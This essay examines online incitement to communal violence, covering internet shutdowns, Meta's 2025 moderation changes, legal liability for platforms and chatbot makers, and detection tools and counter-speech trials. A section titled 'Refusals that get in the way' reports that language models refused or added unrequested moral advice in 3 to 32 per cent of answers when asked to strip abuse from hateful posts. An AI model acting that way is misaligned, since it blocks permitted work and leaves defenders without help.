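Governments often cut off internet access. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, including 85 in Myanmar and 84 in India. Officials commonly justify the shutdowns as a way to stop rumours and prevent violence.

The evidence that internet shutdowns prevent violence is poor. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak compared shutdowns with daily records of protest in India and found that violent protest tended to increase during them, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Governments impose shutdowns where they expect trouble, so part of the increase might have happened anyway. But shutdowns may also contribute to it, because peaceful protest needs more coordination than a riot and a shutdown removes the means of coordinating.

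An internet shutdown can hide violence, as it did in Manipur, in north-eastern India. The state government cut off the internet when fighting broke out between the Meitei and Kuki communities in May 2023. The next day a mob stripped two Kuki women and paraded them naked. A false rumour about the rape of a Meitei woman, shared with a photograph of a murder victim from Delhi, had reportedly helped to provoke attacks on Kuki women. Either the shutdown came too late to stop the rumour, or the rumour spread without the internet. A video of the two women became public only in July, and police made their first arrest within about a day.

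A communications blackout lasted for much of the war in Tigray. Families couldn't find out whether relatives were alive, and reports of massacres took weeks to get out. A shutdown also stops people from calling for help, receiving money or checking a rumour. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the government must publish its shutdown orders and may not suspend the internet indefinitely, but long shutdowns have continued.

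### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write and rate corrections instead. It also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, particularly about immigration and gender, but kept its ban on inciting violence. Its software would now search mainly for illegal and very serious content, such as terrorism, and the company would usually act on lesser violations only after a user reported them.

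Meta argued that its systems had become too strict. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two out of every ten of these removals might have been mistakes. Mistaken removals can silence people who are reporting hatred or describing an attack. Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

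Amnesty International warned that Meta's changes could contribute to mass violence, given Facebook's record in Myanmar and Ethiopia. The Oversight Board said that Meta had made them hastily and had not shown that it first assessed their effect on human rights. Waiting for complaints is also risky where most people who see a hateful post agree with it. Meta's figures showed small rises in bullying and in violent and graphic content in early 2025, but a surge of incitement in one Ethiopian city would barely change prevalence figures for the whole platform.

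Meta's earlier rules also sometimes failed. In April 2025 the Oversight Board ordered the company to remove three posts it had left up during the 2024 riots in England. One called for people to smash mosques, and the other two were images, probably AI-generated, of attacks involving Muslim men.

### Who is legally answerable

The user is the easiest person to hold responsible because laws against incitement generally apply to whoever publishes the words, whether or not a model wrote them. These laws work poorly when the user is anonymous, lives abroad or has the government's support.

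Platforms have more protection. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from most claims over material that other people post. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithms had radicalised the white supremacist who murdered nine Black worshippers in a Charleston church in 2015. The pending Kenyan case against Meta could end differently under Kenyan law.

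The EU's Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for illegal posts it doesn't know about, but requires it to act quickly once it does. Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to public security and fundamental rights. In a serious crisis, the European Commission can require them to take extra measures. A platform that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Regulators can therefore penalise a platform for how it handles risks in general, without proving that a particular post caused a death.

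The legal position of model developers is the least settled. A chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own material, which Section 230 would not protect. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that a chatbot's output was protected speech, and let much of the case go ahead. The parties later agreed to settle. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the user that it could be wrong. By contrast, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI, treating a false claim in a Grok post about a campaign group as the company's own statement.

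None of these cases involved incitement. If courts elsewhere follow the Hamburg approach, a company would be most at risk of liability when its chatbot posts directly in public, as Grok did. The risk would be lower when a user publishes a private answer, because the harm then also depends on the user's decision to publish. With an open-weight model, the developer may not know the user exists.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, but defines it as manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. Using a model to help provoke a riot in one town might fall outside that definition.

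### Labelling rules

The AI Act also requires companies to mark synthetic media in a form that software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are deepfakes. India introduced stricter rules in February 2026. They require platforms and AI services to label realistic synthetic images, audio and video, and to attach permanent identifying data where technically feasible. Large platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer.

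India's definition covers audio and visual material that people could mistake for a real person or event. It leaves out written rumours, obvious cartoons and old footage with a false caption, like the Muzaffarnagar video. Someone trying to start a riot can also use an open-weight image generator that adds no label, and people who have come to expect labels may trust an unlabelled fake more.

The Indian rules also cut the time platforms have to comply with a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three hours. That may be fast enough to stop a rumour. But a platform can't examine a disputed claim about a riot that quickly, and it risks losing its legal protection if it refuses an order, so the easiest course is to delete whatever officials name.

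### When governments misuse these powers

Free-speech advocates object that laws against hateful or false speech depend on officials to decide what is hateful or false. American law leaves very little room for such restrictions. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. This test protects dissidents, but also the propaganda that can circulate for months before an attack.

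Elsewhere, governments have used broader laws against their critics. Ethiopia passed a law against hate speech and disinformation in 2020. Within weeks, prosecutors used it to charge the journalist Yayesew Shimelis, who had reported that the government was preparing 200,000 graves for Covid-19 victims. The law did not protect Meareg Amare the following year. In 2022, Indian police arrested Mohammed Zubair, a Muslim fact-checker who had publicised hate speech by Hindu nationalists, over a joke he had posted four years earlier. The Supreme Court later released him on bail.

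Monitoring tools carry the same risk. OpenAI banned a user who was probably connected to a Chinese government body. The user wanted help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records and flag travel by "high-risk" people connected to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Another user wanted to promote a tool that would scan social media for extremist speech and for ethnic and religious content.

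Complaint systems can also be abused. According to OpenAI, the Chinese operation that targeted Takaichi was part of a wider effort whose staff reported dissidents' accounts for invented violations, sometimes with fabricated evidence. A platform that removes posts quickly after complaints needs an equally quick appeals process, with reviewers who can read the language of the posts. Otherwise, the side with more fake accounts can use the rules to silence the other.

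## Using models for early warning and counter-speech

Language models also cut costs for people trying to prevent violence. A cheap model can read a million posts for a few hundred dollars and translate a denial of a false rumor into ten languages within minutes. This would have helped in Myanmar, where Facebook once had only a handful of reviewers who could read Burmese. But a model can't make officials act on what it finds or frightened people believe the denial.

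### How a model detects incitement

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. To build one, researchers have people label thousands of posts and train the model to predict the labels. The trained model scores each new post for each category and flags the post if a score passes a threshold. A general-purpose language model can do the same job from a written definition and a few examples.

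A lower threshold for flagging posts catches more incitement but also more harmless posts. Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now told a 2025 panel that Meta had cut its threshold for Arabic content from 85 to 25 per cent during a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025). Fatafta described the result as mass censorship of legitimate posts.

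Many classifiers were trained on hate speech, in which slurs are a good clue, but incitement often contains no slurs. For example, a request to buy only from Hindu shops is polite but calls for a boycott of Muslims. Garg, Xu and Singh (2023), in *PACO*, labelled 7,000 sentences from Indian WhatsApp posts that spread fear of Muslims. They counted a sentence as provoking if it attacked the religion or its followers, described real or invented misdeeds, or urged readers to act.

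Existing tools for detecting hate or fear did badly on these sentences. Garg and colleagues measured this with AUC, roughly the chance that a tool scores a random provoking sentence above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The existing tools scored between 0.60 and 0.73, and a model trained on the new labels scored 0.85. The comparison favors the new model because it was trained on the same collection of posts. Its score also comes from a slightly different task with four categories.

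Garg's later research covered X and Gab as well as WhatsApp. Virginia Tech, Garg's university, reports that the new model achieved 86 per cent "efficacy" on WhatsApp data. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many harmless messages the model flagged.

False warnings of an attack are especially hard to identify. *Short is the Road That Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) found that messages spreading fear of Muslims reached more Indian WhatsApp groups than other messages, and that the best classifier was too unreliable to use automatically. Current models are probably better at recognising such messages, but probably not at telling true warnings from false ones.

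### Accuracy in Amharic, Tigrinya and other languages

For *AfriHate* (2025), Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall when a model misses posts in a category or wrongly puts posts there.

| Language | GPT-4o with definitions only | GPT-4o with 20 examples | Smaller model trained on the tweets |
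|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 62 | 68 | 75 |
| Oromo | 60 | 72 | 78 |
| Swahili | 74 | 85 | 91 |
| Tigrinya | 46 | 60 | 78 |

GPT-4o is now old, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap. Encouragingly, a version of the smaller model trained on only about 3,500 Tigrinya tweets scored 76, so a few native speakers can do a lot to improve detection in a neglected language. But the labellers often disagreed about how to label the Tigrinya tweets, which limits how accurate any model can be.

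Local knowledge also matters within a language. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Muhammad and colleagues advise against automatically removing posts with models built on their data, and want native or near-native speakers to check the results.

There is less evidence for Burmese. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) proposes having people who know Myanmar work with engineers, but proposing this method does not show how accurate it is.

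People also mix languages within a sentence, which a model trained on each language separately can misclassify. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (2026) describes the first detector of abuse in mixed Wolof and French, which its developers trained on nearly 145,000 tweets. Few other language pairs have a similar detector.

### Why most alarms are false

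Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when incitement is rare. Nearly half the Amharic tweets in the AfriHate dataset are hateful because the researchers found them by searching for hostile words. The share is far lower in ordinary traffic.

Suppose people in a region write a million posts a day, of which 100 are incitement. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the incitement and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

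correct alarms / all alarms = 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

More than 99% of alarms are false. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each alarm, checking them all takes 84 hours of work a day, or about 11 people.

An operator could have a language model check the flagged posts first. If it keeps 90 per cent of the real incitement and rejects 95 per cent of the false alarms, the totals become:

| Stage | Incitement found | False alarms | Correct alarms | Review time per day |
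|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Classifier, then language model | 81 | 500 | 14% | 5 hours |

The second check costs about $2.50 a day, assuming 500 tokens per post and the cheapest 2026 price of $0.50 per million tokens. It saves ten people's work, which is a large gain for a small organisation. But six in seven of the remaining alarms are false, and the system misses 19 inciting posts a day. The gain would be smaller if the language model made the same mistakes as the classifier, as it might in a language that neither handles well.

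### Refusals that get in the way

Safety training can stop models from helping defenders. For *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to remove the abuse from hateful posts while keeping their meaning. The models refused or added unwanted moral advice in 3 to 32 per cent of their answers, depending on the model and the set of posts.

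The researchers divided each target's share of the refusals by its share of the original posts. A ratio above 1 means that models refused more often than average. The ratio was 1.63 for nationality and 1.49 for religion, but 0.81 for gender. Models were therefore most likely to refuse when posts expressed the kinds of hatred most relevant to communal violence.

Not all of these refusals were clearly mistakes. A calmer version of a threat could help a mediator discuss it with both sides, but it could also help an inciter get past a filter that looks for slurs. The models were also mostly small or old. Still, a monitoring group that relies on one model should test it on real local posts before a crisis, because a refusal during a riot wastes time.

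### How forecasters predict atrocities

Atrocity forecasts usually begin with countries rather than posts. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College run the Early Warning Project, which estimates each country's risk of a new mass killing. It defines a mass killing as one in which armed groups kill at least 1,000 civilians from a targeted group within a year. Its researchers use decades of data on factors such as population, infant mortality, type of government and earlier killings to find which conditions tended to come before new ones. In simplified form, the model is:

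p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

One early-warning model estimates the probability that a mass killing will begin in a country within about two years, using facts about the country and weights estimated from past cases. About two thirds of the countries where a mass killing later began had been among the 30 that the model ranked highest. But new mass killings are rare, so most of the 30 countries on any year's list don't have one. The ranking can help a foreign ministry decide where to send staff, but it is of little use to a police chief who needs to know which town will have a riot on a particular day.

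Language models could give early-warning analysts some of the local detail they lack. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* suggests using them to search social media, news and satellite images for signs of violence, particularly in places that few analysts watch. A model could count warnings of an attack in each district every morning and alert an analyst when the number rises sharply. But an inciter with a thousand fake accounts could cause the same rise, so analysts would need to check whether local people were repeating the warnings.

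There is little evidence that using models improves forecasts. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Generative AI, Mass Atrocities, and Atrocity Prevention* (2025), a background paper for an April 2025 seminar, lists early warning, public education, counter-messaging and humanitarian response as possible uses. It also proposes a research agenda, which is sensible because most of these uses are still ideas. IPIE (2025), an international panel of researchers, reviewed over 600 articles and reported that people already use AI to strengthen early warning, but this doesn't show that AI has made the warnings more accurate.

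### Warnings without action

On 11 January 1994, three months before the Rwandan genocide, the commander of the UN peacekeepers there, Roméo Dallaire, told headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. Headquarters refused to let him seize the weapons. A speaker at the UN Human Rights Council argued that identifying early warning signals could have averted numerous atrocities, but in Rwanda a better forecast would have made little difference unless it had also changed headquarters' decision.

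Governments have many reasons not to act. Intervention is expensive, the state responsible may be an ally, and successful prevention looks like a false alarm because no violence follows. At a 2025 debate, delegates complained that international responses were inconsistent and selective, according to GICJ's *HRC59*. Officials who want to help may not know how. At a United States Holocaust Memorial Museum workshop, museum staff pointed out that policymakers never face an "average" case, and participants discussed how hard it is to determine the effects of past interventions.

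The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, which campaigns for action against mass atrocities, is trying to reach the people who make these decisions. In *Evolving Technologies and Atrocity Prevention* (2026), it asks them to consider atrocity risks when they write rules for technology, and says it now includes digital technology in its monitoring of individual countries. In September 2026 it discussed AI and atrocity prevention with the UN human rights office's innovation hub and five governments. This work addresses the right problem, but a discussion doesn't commit anyone to act on future warnings.

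### What counter-speech can change

Counter-speech is a message meant to weaken hateful speech without removing it. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck ran the most relevant experiment, described in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009). She randomly assigned Rwandan communities to listen for a year to a radio soap opera about either reconciliation or health.

The reconciliation programme changed what listeners thought other people considered acceptable, for example about marriage between groups, and made them more willing to disagree openly, but it did little to change their personal beliefs. What people think others accept also affects whether they join a mob. However, the programme ran for a year in peacetime, with professional writers and actors, so the result is weak evidence of what a message sent on the night of a riot would do.

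Online replies have had smaller effects. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) used human-controlled accounts to reply to xenophobic tweets by 1,350 users. Some replies appealed to empathy by pointing out how much such language hurts the group concerned, others used humour or warned that friends and family could see the tweet, and a control group got no reply. The empathy replies made users 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet and reduced the number of xenophobic tweets they sent over the next four weeks by 1.3.

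Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* describes the second result as a fall of about a third. That result is uncertain because it narrowly missed statistical significance even before the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

A larger trial found a weaker effect. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) studied the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets. Replies that encouraged them to take the minority's perspective raised the share who deleted the tweet from 5.1 to 8.7 per cent. The tweets also averaged 0.9 likes instead of 2.0, but the senders did not post significantly less xenophobic material afterwards. Of 418 answers to the researchers' messages, 13 were apologetic and 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account.

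### Replies written by AI

AI could make counter-speech replies almost free, but it isn't clear that they work. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, randomly assigned 2,664 users who had posted hate on X to get a standard reply, a reply that Llama 3 had tailored to their post, or no reply. Standard warnings about the consequences reduced hate speech, but the tailored replies didn't and may have made it worse. One possible reason is that users recognised the tailored replies as machine-written.

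This also conflicts with the 2021 trial, in which warnings had no clear effect. Evidently, a result from one set of users and one wording doesn't reliably apply to others.

Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, got a better result by measuring engagement. They posted 753 AI-written replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland, and engagement fell by more than 20 per cent for tweets with at least ten views. The replies may therefore have discouraged bystanders from spreading the hate, whatever their effect on its authors. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) is also more favourable to tailoring, and notes that most earlier systems ignored the conversation around the hateful message.

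None of these trials measured violence. Deleting a tweet two days later would not have helped if a crowd had already acted on it.

### Attackers and defenders

People often say that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. The arithmetic is less discouraging. Suppose inciters spread 20 rumours and each has a 1 per cent chance of starting a riot. The chance of at least one riot is:

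1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

If defenders stop nine rumours in ten, the chance for each falls to 0.1 per cent and the total to 2 per cent. That is a very large benefit, even though two rumours still get through on average. But if AI lets the inciters spread 200 rumours instead of 20, the total returns to 18 per cent. This assumes that the extra rumours are as convincing as the first and that people have time to read them all, which is unlikely. It also assumes defenders can still stop nine in ten when there are ten times as many to check.

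Countering a false rumour takes longer than starting one. An inciter can make up a story about a burned temple in a minute, but somebody has to visit the temple before denying it. The denial then has to reach people in every language in which the rumour is spreading, through someone they trust. A model can translate the denial, but a mistake in the Tigrinya version, for example, could discredit the whole message. Limits on message forwarding also slow the denial as well as the rumour.

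Defenders have an advantage because they can work openly. Before an election, clerics, teachers and radio presenters from both communities can agree on who will check a rumour and who will announce the result. These people already have the audience that a covert operation needs years to build. A model can help them prepare announcements in each language in advance.
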